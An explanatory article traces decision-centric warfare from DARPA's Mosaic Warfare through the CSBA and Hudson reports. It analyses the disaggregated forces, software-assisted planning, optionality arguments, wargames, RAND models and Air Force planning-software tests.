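# Decision-centric warfare: the Hudson Institute's concept and its roots in DARPA's Mosaic Warfare

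## From DARPA's Mosaic Warfare to the Hudson report

Decision-centric warfare is a proposal for how the United States should fight other major military powers, above all China. Its advocates want US commanders to win by making faster and better decisions than their opponents, and by making the opponents' decisions slower and worse. US forces would still destroy enemy forces, but would no longer rely mainly on this to win. The idea grew out of Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Two Washington think tanks then developed it in detail, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in 2020 and the Hudson Institute in 2021.

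*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), the CSBA study, begins with the network of long-range sensors and precision missiles that China has built on its own soil, close to Taiwan. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US and allied forces could assemble safely in countries next to Iraq, but to reverse a quick seizure of Taiwan they would have to deploy under missile fire against a nuclear power. The study concludes that the United States must be able to stop an attack while it is happening, which means keeping forces near China. The large formations US forces now rely on, such as carrier strike groups, are easy to detect there and expensive to lose.

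They also don't think the Pentagon can solve the problem through procurement. Its 2020 budget put more than $100 billion into crewed, multi-mission ships and aircraft, about 20 times what it spent developing and buying smaller uncrewed systems. Complex platforms also change slowly. During the 30-year development of the F-22 fighter, the Soviet and then Russian military fielded six generations of the air defenses it was meant to beat.

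China's military doctrine adds to the problem. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) plans for what it calls system destruction warfare, which attacks the components and communications links that hold an opponent's forces together. Extracts from the 2021 report in Hudson Institute's *Weekend Reads* (2021) describe these attacks as both electronic and physical, with false information to confuse the opponent further. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), from another Washington think tank, likewise treats a future war between major powers as a collision of two such systems. An attacker who can map the system in advance has a great advantage. The CSBA authors think US forces are easy to map, because an enemy can easily tell which unit does what and can detect or infer the links between them.

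Much of the pressure from China also stays below the level of war. In this "gray zone", military and paramilitary forces press territorial claims in steps too small to justify a large military response. Clark's *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the two poor options this leaves the United States. It can send a few expensive ships or aircraft, which the adversary could overwhelm near its own coast, or a formation big enough to protect itself, which is probably out of proportion to the provocation.

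### Attrition, maneuver and networks

Attrition warfare aims to destroy so much of the enemy's force that it can no longer fight. The CSBA report attributes this aim to the US military's formations, which concentrate firepower and defend one another. It favors keeping the enemy from reaching its objective by confronting it with several dilemmas at once. It defines a dilemma as a situation in which the enemy dislikes every feasible choice, because each risks losses or takes it farther from its goal. Clark allows for an exception in his December 2021 paper, which is that a government fighting for its survival will probably turn to attrition, and then the lethality and toughness of individual units could matter as much as good decisions. A war over Taiwan could reach that point.

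Decision-centric warfare is much closer to maneuver warfare, which aims to break up the enemy's ability to act as a coherent force. It does this either by keeping the enemy from reaching its objective on time (dislocation) or by striking something essential to its campaign, such as its supplies or command system (disruption). The CSBA authors call their approach a variation on maneuver warfare. They also borrow from John Boyd, a US military theorist who divided decision-making into a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. They argue that commercial and military sensors are now so common that neither side can expect to stay unobserved. In their view, US forces can still attack the enemy's orientation, which is its understanding of what it sees, including which targets matter and what the US force is trying to do and how.

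According to Clark, the proposal adds to maneuver warfare a kind of force and a way of commanding it that together yield more courses of action, which are plans stating which units do which tasks, and how. He also extends the idea beyond battles and campaigns to national strategy and to the development of new equipment before any fighting starts.

The concept of network-centric warfare dates from a 1998 article by Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka. *Decision-Centric Warfare* (DeLange, 2006) quotes the standard definition, a concept that "generates increased combat power by networking sensors, decision makers and shooters". In theory, a better network gives all units the same picture of the battle, so they can coordinate among themselves and act sooner. The CSBA report objects that a capable enemy will jam the links this requires. It adds that network-centric warfare centralizes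 command and improves only one's own decisions, without affecting the enemy's.

The charge of centralizing is the weakest of these, because the standard definition of network-centric warfare includes "self-synchronization", in which units coordinate with one another rather than wait for headquarters. DeLange, an Air Force major at the Naval War College, proposed "decision-centric warfare" as a better name for network-centric warfare, arguing that decisions had been the point all along. The firmer differences are the deliberate attack on the enemy's decisions and the assumption that communications will often fail.

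That assumption changes how the CSBA authors think about command and control (C2), the people, processes and systems that commanders use to make decisions and direct forces. Network-centric planners build a network to serve a chain of command, whereas the CSBA authors start with whatever communications survive and give each commander the units he or she can reach. They call this context-centric C3 (command, control and communications).

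The Pentagon has meanwhile been pursuing Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to link the decisions and data of all the services. It includes the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch. The Pentagon later renamed it CJADC2, adding "combined" for allies. Clark warned in *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War* that trying to connect every sensor to every shooter across a theater would repeat the failure of network-centric warfare.

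### From a DARPA metaphor to two think-tank reports

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office announced Mosaic Warfare on August 4, 2017. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), an article for the agency's 60th anniversary, credits the term to the office's director, Thomas Burns, and his deputy, Dan Patt. Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each engineered to fit one place in one picture. He wanted weapons that were more like mosaic tiles, which can be used in any number of pictures. In one of the article's examples, four F-16s face four enemy fighters. A mosaic commander would send four cheap drones ahead of the F-16s, each with a different sensor or weapon, so that the enemy has far more to work out.

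Patt's argument rested partly on the number of possible kill chains. A kill chain is the sequence from sensing a target, through deciding, to acting on it. Ten aircraft that each do all three alone form ten kill chains. If any of the ten sensors could serve any of the ten decision-makers and any of the ten weapons, they could form 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, and losing one sensor would still leave 900. This requires every part to be able to communicate with every other, and Patt acknowledged how hard that had been. The US military had linked airborne sensors to missiles late in the Cold War under the Assault Breaker program, but each link took years of engineering, and he called the result "very brittle".

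By 2018 Patt had left DARPA to run a robotics company and had become a nonresident fellow at CSBA. There he worked with Bryan Clark, a former submariner who had been special assistant to the head of the Navy, and Harrison Schramm, an operations researcher and former helicopter pilot. On April 29, 2019, the three published a first version of their argument, "Decision Maneuver", in the online journal *Over the Horizon*. They criticized the Pentagon for fitting new technology into old ways of fighting. Project Maven, for instance, used AI to interpret images faster and more accurately, but did not change how the military planned missions or chose targets. They proposed instead that software assemble groups of units under a human commander's direction, and named Mosaic Warfare as one way to do it.

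The Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank tied to the Air Force Association, published its own study of Mosaic Warfare in September 2019. CSBA's study followed on February 11, 2020. DARPA sponsored it, and the authors thank two DARPA officials for their guidance. The authors tested the concept in three wargames, reported only "some evidence" for it, and asked for more research.

Clark left CSBA in 2019, according to his staff biography (Hudson Institute, *Bryan Clark*), although the study still lists him as a senior fellow there. At the Hudson Institute he directs the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology, whose board of advisors includes executives of defense companies such as Anduril and Mercury Systems (Hudson Institute, *About the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*). In 2021 he, Patt and Timothy Walton, also of Hudson, published *Implementing Decision-Centric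 Warfare: Elevating Command and Control to Gain an Optionality Advantage*. Hudson held a panel on the subject on March 24 of that year, which Patt moderated. The speakers included Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, the Joint Staff's director for command, control and communications, and Tim Grayson, who had succeeded Burns at DARPA's Strategic Technology Office (Hudson Institute, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare and the Future of Joint Command and Control*, 2021).

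DARPA very probably paid for the Hudson report too. In *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt mention "our recent study for DARPA" without naming it, and summarize a finding that matches the report's theme. If DARPA did pay, the agency that invented Mosaic Warfare sponsored both of the main reports supporting the concept, and a man who helped coin the term co-wrote them. Neither report would then be an outside assessment, though this arrangement is common in defense research and does not make the argument wrong.

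### How the 2021 report differs from the 2020 study

Both versions have the same basic design. The military breaks up some of its large multi-mission units into more numerous, simpler ones, and people set tasks and limits while software proposes which units carry out the tasks. CSBA's example at sea is a frigate with several uncrewed vessels in place of three destroyers. CSBA wanted to replace only part of the force. It estimated that a tenth of projected procurement spending from 2019 to 2035 came to about $200 billion, and it built the mosaic force for its wargames with roughly half of that.

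"Optionality" went from a line in a 2020 diagram to the title of the 2021 report. The diagram has the formula "Create optionality for blue = Create complexity for red", where blue is the United States and red is the enemy. But the 2020 measures of success were the number of dilemmas facing the enemy and the speed with which US forces could impose them. By 2021 the goal was an "optionality advantage", which Clark defines as the ability to carry out a larger and more diverse set of courses of action than the opponent can. Options are easier to count than an enemy's dilemmas, but they are a less direct measure of progress toward victory, because having more of them helps only if some are good.

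At the March panel, Clark contrasted optionality with "forecast-centric" planning, in remarks reproduced in *Optionality* (2021), a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk. Forecast-centric planners choose a course of action, give it the resources it needs and send everything else elsewhere. This is efficient if they have predicted correctly, but Clark doubts that they can against an opponent with China's resources. The post itself adds that options are valuable only under uncertainty, because a commander who knew everything would need only the best plan.

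Command and control (C2), the second half of the argument, also became more prominent. In 2020 the authors called for changes to both the force and its C2, and described the C2 changes as "perhaps the most disruptive element". The 2021 subtitle puts C2 first. Clark's December paper, parts of which closely follow Hudson's extracts from the report, explains why. The services were already moving toward smaller and more dispersed units, and the technology for these was well funded and fairly mature, but planning had not kept up. A staff faced with too many possible combinations will fall back on doctrine and habit, which an enemy can predict, and leave the extra options unused. Walton's briefing slides, *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, likewise rank C3 and institutional reform as the most important changes.

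Clark and Patt also grew more supportive of mission command, the practice of letting subordinate leaders act on their own initiative within a senior commander's intent. The 2020 study warned that mission command "as currently practiced" would undermine the effort, because junior officers without planning staffs might decide badly or predictably. Their later commentary argues that it should be the military's primary method, partly because the variety of junior leaders' choices would make US forces harder to predict. The two positions are compatible, since both would give junior officers planning software, but the emphasis has nearly reversed.

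Clark's December paper goes further into how the Pentagon itself is organized. The services now assemble most groups of units before sending them overseas. Clark would let the regional commanders who use those forces recombine them on the spot, with a dedicated cell on each commander's staff to judge when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* summarizes a July 2021 follow-up report that develops this idea.

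The largest shift may be in how the authors saw China. "Decision Maneuver" had promised a prolonged advantage to whichever country moved first into a new kind of military competition, and in 2020 the authors still hoped that would be the United States. They described the PLA's forces as relatively inflexible and therefore a good target for a mosaic force. Hudson's extracts from the 2021 report instead describe adversaries that "have already made the leap to decision-centric warfare" and also have a home-field advantage. This makes the proposal more urgent but undercuts the earlier promise of a long lead, because the United States would be joining a competition that its rivals had already entered.

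## How commanders and software would assemble a force

In remarks that Acquisition Talk reproduced, Clark told Hudson's March 2021 panel that a military gets its options from the design of its forces and the way it commands them. This section covers design first because the planning software makes sense only for a force with many small units.

### Breaking up the big units

Most US ships, aircraft and ground formations carry their own sensors, command systems and weapons. A disaggregated force would spread these functions over a larger number of simpler units. In one example from Clark and colleagues, a frigate and uncrewed vessels would replace three destroyers. In the air, a single strike fighter could replace a section, usually two fighters, by acting as the command post for long-range missiles and for drones that carry sensors and jammers. On land, smaller units would get ground robots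 and drones to help with defense, scouting and supply.

Commanders could combine these pieces into many different force packages, or groups of units assigned to particular tasks. They could also change a unit's role during an operation, such as by using a drone sent as a sensor as a decoy or radio relay instead. If an enemy had built its defense around sinking aircraft carriers with ballistic missiles, a disaggregated force could strike without carrier aircraft, with drones and with missiles fired from submarines and uncrewed vessels.

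Clark also argues for specialized small units on budgetary grounds. If the Pentagon split its forces into more units that could each do everything, it could not afford enough of them. If it made every unit cheap, none could carry expensive equipment such as air defenses or long-range missiles. His closest existing model is US special operations forces, which consist mostly of small, specialized units with a few larger ones in support. He thinks training, equipping and planning for the whole military in the same way would cost too much and take too long.

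Small units carry less fuel than large ones, so they can't travel as far or stay as long, and they are less able to protect themselves. Uncrewed vessels have nobody aboard to make repairs and may have little backup equipment. Many small units would also lack the space and communications that a commander's staff needs. Proponents of the concept would compensate with larger numbers and automated resupply, and by treating some units as expendable. A scattered force would have to rely on stores placed in advance, local foraging and 3D printing for its supplies, and the proponents say this needs more research.

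Large ships and aircraft would often have to carry or escort the small units into the region. This weakens one argument for the design, because its proponents consider large ships near China too easy to find and too valuable to lose. They answer that the small units could engage the enemy at the start of a war while the large ships and aircraft withdraw. They would also keep conventional units for counterinsurgency and for deployments where a familiar, predictable force reassures allies.

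### From task orders to a plan

A human staff would struggle to plan for so many units, so the authors would leave much of the planning to software, under what they call human command and machine control. Hudson Institute compares this to Uber and Google Maps, which sort through thousands of possible routes for a traveler. In the process that Clark and colleagues describe:

1. The commander decides on an overall approach and enters the tasks. In the CSBA wargames, each order included the task's location, timing, priority and acceptable risk. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
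2. The software finds the units in communication, up to a number that one commander can manage. The commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. The software asks each available unit what it could contribute. The units "bid" on tasks with data such as their distance, condition and equipment.
4. The software simulates possible combinations and proposes one or more courses of action (COAs). Each COA specifies the force package for every task, its tactics and its movements. The wargame software offered three.
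5. The commander checks the COAs against the strategy and the orders from above, then approves one or changes the task orders and runs the software again.
6. The staff, or eventually the software, sends out the orders. Units report back when they finish, or when they meet something the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force.

The process uses narrow AI, mainly to predict how likely a course of action is to succeed. Conventional simulations can also do this, but a detailed one may take minutes, which is too long for a decision due in seconds. A machine-learning model could make the prediction much faster by comparing the plan with past operations. Individual drones might also use AI to recognize targets or avoid threats. A "general" AI would choose the tasks, write its own orders and approve the resulting plan, but the concept reserves those decisions for people.

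A commander would approve the plan but not every action taken under it. Once units had their tasks, they would operate autonomously, and if they lost contact they would coordinate by using their own sensors and predicting what the other units were doing. Commanders are also expected to delegate more as they gain confidence in the software, which would begin by advising them and might later manage how tasks are carried out.

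### A worked example of the auction

The wargame software handled tasks in order of priority and matched units to each one through an auction-like process. A simple version of this method is fast, but it can waste a versatile unit. In this invented example, a commander has two drones and two tasks, and task A has priority over task B. The table gives each drone's probability of success at each task.

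| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone X | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Drone Y | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The software fills task A first. Drone X has the better bid, so it gets A, and Y is left with B, which it does poorly. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that both tasks succeed is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Swapping the drones raises it to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, about three times as high. The swap lowers the chance of success at A by only 0.1 and raises it at B by 0.5.

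The software's plan could still be the right one. If success at A is worth more than five times as much as success at B, the small loss at A outweighs the large gain at B. But a priority list only ranks A above B. The commander has a better idea of how much more A matters, which is one reason for a person to review the plan.

The wargame rules made this kind of correction awkward. Commanders who rejected a plan could not reassign the units themselves. They had to change their orders and run the software again, which helped prevent them from falling back on familiar tactics. In this example, the commander could get the better plan by putting B first, so that X gets B and Y gets A, but that would mean falsely telling the software that B matters more than A.

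A better algorithm would compare whole assignments instead of filling one task at a time. Clark and colleagues write that a real system could "exhaustively assess" the combinations of units and tactics. That is easy with two drones, but the number of combinations grows quickly as units are added. If each of 20 units can join any one of five tasks or stay in reserve, there are 6²⁰ possible assignments, or about 3.7 quadrillion, before counting different tactics. Software can rule out many of these without simulating them, but it still has to evaluate how units would work together, since a sensor may be useless without a weapon.

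Clark and Patt later acknowledged that building every plan from scratch would probably be infeasible. They suggested that the software start from "playbooks", collections of courses of action from earlier real or simulated operations, and adapt one to the current mission. Walton also recommends this method, called analogous problem-solving, for building plans quickly.

Playbooks would save time, but they could also make US forces more predictable, which the approach is meant to avoid. In his December 2021 paper, Clark contrasts the tools he wants with the playbooks planners use today, and calls for software that can go beyond past engagements and doctrine. Simulated operations might supply some unfamiliar plans, but only if the simulations go beyond current doctrine.

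### Commanding the units within reach

Context-centric C3, which gives commanders the units they can communicate with, would also depend on software. If jamming split a dispersed force into two clusters, the software would form two cells, each under a commander who could reach its units. Where possible, it would keep closely related tasks under one commander, because two commanders who can't talk to each other might pursue conflicting priorities. It would leave out units that are too hard to reach or that the tasks don't require.

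Within a cell, messages would pass from unit to unit, so each unit would need a direct link to only one other. The cells would exchange data whenever they could and predict each other's movements between exchanges. Clark and Patt say a tool like DyNAMO, a DARPA network management system, could connect commanders with nearby units despite jamming and incompatible radios.

Clark and Patt believe this arrangement would fix the weakness they saw in mission command, because the software would do much of the planning that a cut-off junior officer has no staff to do. They also see an advantage in leaving more decisions to such officers, who can wait for more accurate information, while distant leaders who expect to lose contact have to choose several steps ahead.

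Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, also want AI to support mission command. Their AI would condense field reports for senior commanders and distill guidance for subordinates. This would require a working link to headquarters, while the software in context-centric C3 would be most valuable when that link fails.

Their preference for local command also explains why Clark and Patt objected to JADC2. Besides the risk of jamming, they pointed out in January 2021 that the US military's equipment spans several generations and only part of it is useful in any given situation, so many of the links between sensors and shooters would be of little use. They wanted the Pentagon to put decision support first, including tools that estimate how a course of action chosen now would affect the options available later.

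They did welcome a recent statement by Lieutenant General Crall describing JADC2 as a new approach to decision-making. But in his December paper, Clark found that development under JADC2 had still focused largely on communications. An article in War on the Rocks similarly complains that the Pentagon has put its effort into control, the tools for directing and monitoring action after a decision, and has neglected command, the making of decisions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Clark and Patt wrote *One-Size-Fits-None*, a report that, according to Hudson Institute, criticizes the Pentagon's heavy reliance on centralized decision-making.

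Context-centric C3 has more in common with JADC2 than Clark and colleagues' criticism of JADC2 suggests. A commander can't combine whatever units are nearby unless those units can exchange data, which Clark and colleagues call a significant challenge because US forces use so many communications standards. They mention two partial remedies: BACN, an airborne gateway between different systems, and STITCHES, DARPA software that translates between them. Their wargames assumed that the mosaic force's units could communicate. Context-centric C3 would remove the need for constant coverage of a whole theater, but almost any two units might still have to work together when they met, which would require much of the same technical work as JADC2.

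### Trust, data and time

A commander has to decide whether to trust the software, and machine-learning models make this harder because people can't easily trace their predictions back to the data. Clark and colleagues therefore consider explanations essential. They suggest a graphic that shows how the force would move, which units would form the kill chain and what communications they would need. This would make the plan clear but show little about why the model predicts that it will work.

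Players in the wargames accepted most of the plans but asked to see how much each unit contributes to the chance of success, which would help more. In the auction example, a commander who saw that X was only slightly better than Y at task A would quickly notice the better assignment.

The predictions also depend on data that may not exist. Clark and colleagues explain that deep neural networks need large amounts of data very similar to the data they will process in use. Developers of facial recognition have plenty of labeled photographs, but there are few records of electronic attacks on air defense radars, and some of those may involve imitation or simulated radars. Where data is scarce, Clark and colleagues would use methods that can work with less of it, such as Bayesian inference. Those methods would still give poor predictions if the simulated radars behaved differently from the enemy's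 real ones, or if the commander's estimate of the enemy was wrong.

This problem is probably worst for the unconventional plans the authors value most, since the model would have few similar operations to learn from. They accept that some of these plans may have a lower probability of success than traditional tactics, but argue that they could work better in practice because the enemy would not expect them. If so, the software's estimate leaves out the benefit of surprise, and the commander has to judge that benefit with little help.

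Careful review also takes time. While a commander studies the courses of action, units may move out of position, lose contact or be destroyed. The paper predicts a much shorter delay than in traditional planning but concedes that repeated reruns could use up some of the speed advantage. Commanders would therefore feel some pressure to approve the first acceptable plan.

In an extreme, fictional example of this pressure in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI system called ARGUS has already drafted the strike orders and gives the commander 60 seconds to authorize them. In the two-drone example, a commander who rushed to approve the first plan would have a 0.18 chance of completing both tasks. Rerunning the software could raise that to 0.56, provided that both drones were still in position when the new plan arrived.

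## Whether more options give an advantage

The small units and the planning software are both meant to produce an optionality advantage, so the proposal depends on whether having one helps a military win. Clark gave the plainest version of the argument in his January 2021 commentary on JADC2:

1. A force with more units, and more kinds of units, can combine them in more ways, so its commander has more COAs to choose from.
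2. A commander with more COAs is likely to choose a better one, and to choose it sooner.
3. The opponent has to assess and prepare for a greater variety of US actions, so it decides more slowly and less well.

In his December paper, Clark adds that the effect would build on itself, because US forces that acted faster and in more places would close off some of the opponent's COAs.

Adding plans helps most when there are only a few. Suppose each plan has a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 49 percent with three plans (1 − 0.8³), 89 percent with ten and 99 percent with 20, so another thousand would add almost nothing. The plans also have to be different, because ten versions of the same air strike might all fail for the same reason. This is presumably why Clark wants a more diverse set of courses of action as well as a larger one.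 Even then, a good plan is useful only if the commander can recognize it.

Extra options do less to speed up planning. In this example, a commander who checked plans one at a time would need about five checks to find one that works, whether the list had 50 plans or 5,000. Planning gets faster if the average plan improves or if the software checks plans more quickly. Clark and colleagues also argue that commanders may approve a plan sooner if they know they can easily rearrange the force later.

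The opponent would have to develop more kinds of countermeasures or accept that some US plans would get around its defenses. But it might find one response that works against many combinations, such as jamming the links they all depend on.

Clark and colleagues draw historical support from the Second World War, when Allied deception and suppression kept many German fighters and submarines from finding or reaching their targets in time. They call this "virtual attrition" because German losses were not high enough to stop operations. Success in both the air and submarine campaigns depended largely on which side could field new electronic equipment and tactics faster, so the campaigns are better evidence for attacking an enemy's decisions than for having many combinations of units.

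### Planning for a forecast or keeping options open

The alternative is forecast-centric planning, which Clark criticized at Hudson's March 2021 panel. According to Walton, it aims for a precise solution to a narrow problem, but relies on many assumptions and could lead to an ineffective one. Decision-centric planners would give up some efficiency to have more options later. Their equipment might suit any one task less precisely, but they could adapt as they learned more.

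A simple example shows when this trade is worthwhile. Force A has a 90 percent chance of success in the war that planners expect and a 30 percent chance in any other. Force B is more flexible and has a 70 percent chance in either case. Force A is the better choice only if the planners are more than two-thirds sure of their forecast.

Clark doubts that the Pentagon can be that sure, because its adversaries deliberately avoid the kinds of war it has prepared for. In his view, preparing for a forecast war therefore makes the forecast somewhat less accurate. He applies the same reasoning to buying weapons. The Pentagon sets requirements by predicting how planned systems will perform in forecast scenarios. Clark would have analysts test all the reasonable combinations of units in a realistic range of situations and report how widely the results vary instead of giving a single answer.

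### What the complexity score counts

To measure options in their wargames, Clark and colleagues gave each force package a complexity score, the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains it could form. Each extra point means about 2.7 times as many kill chains. The table applies the score to invented forces.

| Force package | Possible kill chains | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|
| Three self-contained ships | 3 | 1.10 |
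| The same ships, able to share sensors, command and weapons | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3.30 |
| Four sensors, three command nodes and five weapons, all interoperable | 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 | 4.09 |
| The same 12 units plus a useless fifth sensor | 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 | 4.32 |
| The original 12 units, split by jamming into two groups | 4 + 12 = 16 | 2.77 |

In the last row, one group has two sensors, one command node and two weapons, and the other has two sensors, two command nodes and three weapons. The jamming removes almost three-quarters of the kill chains without destroying anything.

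The useless sensor raises the score without improving any plan. That may be fair if the score is meant to measure the enemy's burden, since an enemy can't easily tell a useless sensor from a good one. But the score is misleading as a measure of the US commander's choices, because it counts options without weighing their quality.

In the second row, just connecting the three ships with communications links produces nearly three-quarters of the rise in score between the self-contained ships and the 12 interoperable units. A high score therefore only partly supports breaking up large units.

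### CSBA's three wargames

CSBA compared a mosaic force with a traditional one in three wargames. The traditional team had the force the Pentagon already intended to build, and planned much as a military staff does today. The mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, each with a third of the mosaic units and a simple version of the planning software. The two forces had roughly equal overall capability.

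The scenarios were set around 2035, against increasingly capable opponents. In the first, US forces had to evacuate civilians from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and support its government against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies, and had to rescue hostages and retrieve nuclear material. The third and hardest was an attack on a network of radars, air defenses and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, during a wider war in the Indian Ocean. All three conflicts lasted less than a month and spanned no more than 300 nautical miles. CSBA designed them to be contained and unlikely to escalate into large-scale war, so they did not test how a mosaic force would perform in one.

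The enemy forces followed a script rather than the decisions of an opposing team, though the umpires could change the script in response to what the US teams did. The umpires worked out the results with a deterministic model, in which the same moves always produce the same outcome. They could therefore replay a turn to see what a different force package would have achieved, but they could not see how often bad luck would ruin a risky plan.

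The mosaic force packages were far more complex by the authors' measure. In the third game, at least three-quarters of them scored higher than three-quarters of the traditional team's packages, meaning they could form more kill chains.

The mosaic team also carried out more actions at the same time, although its lead narrowed in the third game. By then, returning players on the traditional team had begun to leave tactics to subordinate units, as in mission command, and spent their time on the overall plan. This worked until they suffered losses and had to pay closer attention to tactics. Their fifth turn then took so long to plan that they had no time for a sixth. Still, they closed part of the gap without new units or software, which suggests that the military could get some of the benefit cheaply.

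Mosaic planning times were shorter and more consistent than the traditional team's. Clark and colleagues credit this partly to the software, because players regarded its proposals as "85 percent solutions" that needed only fine-tuning. They concede that the traditional team might have planned faster with a tool that predicted how well its force packages would perform.

In the third game, both teams began with simultaneous attacks across the region. The mosaic team accepted worse odds in many small actions, then concentrated on the main missile sites, then spread out again to keep the enemy from recovering. It reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases. The traditional team lost so much of its smaller, costlier force that it had to attack targets one after another, and it never reached its objectives. The mosaic team lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its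 losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's. Clark later recommended much the same sequence of attacks to keep an optionality advantage through a longer conflict.

The authors acknowledge weaknesses in these games. The three mosaic planning cells had more people in total than the traditional team, which may have let them plan more tasks, although the smaller team may also have had an advantage because fewer people had to agree. The designers assumed that engineers would solve the main technical problems in logistics, communications, AI-enabled control and autonomous systems, though the games included jamming.

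The authors also wanted to test whether commanders could come to trust the software's plans. Players readily accepted the plans, but this is weak evidence that commanders could trust them, because the players did little analysis and the game software had none of the simulation tools a real system would need. Players chose among the software's three proposals by relying on a single number attached to each, which was not a true measure of the force's capability.

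Another problem is that the teams differed in both their forces and their methods of command. If CSBA had given the planning software to a team with traditional forces, it could have seen how much of the mosaic team's speed came from the software alone.

The largest gap concerns the enemy's decisions, because a scripted enemy can't become confused or overwhelmed. The umpires changed the enemy's plans in response to some mosaic actions, but not necessarily because of the force's complexity. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out whether complexity made the enemy's decisions worse. They recommend that future games use a live enemy team and explore what happens if the enemy also has a mosaic force.

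Walton was less careful when he reused the results in 2021. According to the title of one slide, the games "revealed optionality improves pace of operations". The mosaic team did act faster, but the software and the extra people could also explain that.

Writing in War on the Rocks, people who ran another set of Mosaic Warfare games judged the concept viable. They too asked for more wargames, as well as field experiments.

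### RAND's models

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied the idea with simpler models. One was a Colonel Blotto game, a standard problem in game theory in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it.

An invented example shows why dividing a force more finely can help. Two sides, each with a total strength of 6, fight over three battlefields. One side has two blocks of 3, and the other has six single units. The side with single units sends 4 of them to a battlefield chosen at random and 1 to each of the others. If the opponent places its blocks on two different battlefields, the group of 4 has a two-thirds chance of facing a block of 3. When it does, the single units win there and also take the battlefield the opponent left empty. If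 the opponent puts both blocks in one place, it loses the other two battlefields. The side with single units therefore wins most of the battlefields at least two-thirds of the time.

*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) found that this kind of advantage shrinks as the forces grow. A likely reason is that a side with many large blocks can also divide its strength fairly finely. An earlier DARPA-sponsored RAND working paper, *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2020), has a similar result. Splitting a force into smaller pieces made it more robust to random equipment failures when resources were scarce, but not when they were plentiful.

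When the researchers gave the players several types of capability and made the battlefields respond differently to them, the mosaic side instead kept its advantage however large the forces were. This version is closer to a real war, where a jammer can't replace a missile. Grana and colleagues still want more realistic games, with mixtures of large and small units, sensors that can work repeatedly and missiles that run out.

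The Blotto results support the claim that more options can lead to better choices. They hold even against an opponent who plays as well as possible, which is a harder test than CSBA's scripted enemy. But the researchers solved the game with an algorithm, so the model leaves out the time and effort that decisions take. It therefore can't show whether extra options would slow or confuse a human commander.

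RAND's other study, *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021), which DARPA also sponsored, tested whether a force can turn its many possible combinations into useful action. It simulated attacks on targets by units that had every capability and units that had only a few. Splitting up the capabilities increased the pace of operations against simple targets, which require few capabilities. Against more complex targets, it helped only when the separate units could coordinate effectively.

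For example, if three drones divide up an aircraft's camera, jammer and missile, they can deal with three simple targets at once, but a target that requires all three items has to wait for the slowest drone. The researchers tried several methods of coordination and concluded that the problem needs much more investment. This supports Clark's view that C2 should be the priority, but it also means that breaking up large units before solving the C2 problem could leave a force with fewer workable options against difficult targets.

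A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), also favors some elements of the concept. It recommends that the US military look for uses of AI that take advantage of mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. The report is a preliminary assessment of AI's effects on war and does not test the optionality argument.

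### The Air Force's tests of planning software

The US Air Force has tested planning software with its own operators in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It had completed the first, in Las Vegas, by June 2025 (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

DASH 2 followed that summer. Six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working without them. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The tools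 were about as accurate as people.

Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Advanced Battle Management System, told a conference that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this is 400 times as many per second. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his measured account with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release.

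Claude's figures come from a task in which the aircraft and weapons were given. DASH 2 was therefore a cleaner test of planning software than CSBA's games, where the mosaic team also had a different force. It supports the claim that software can produce more COAs, and sooner, but a long list takes work to check. In one case, only 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. If a tool with 70 percent validity offered 300 plans, someone would have to identify the 90 or so that were unusable.

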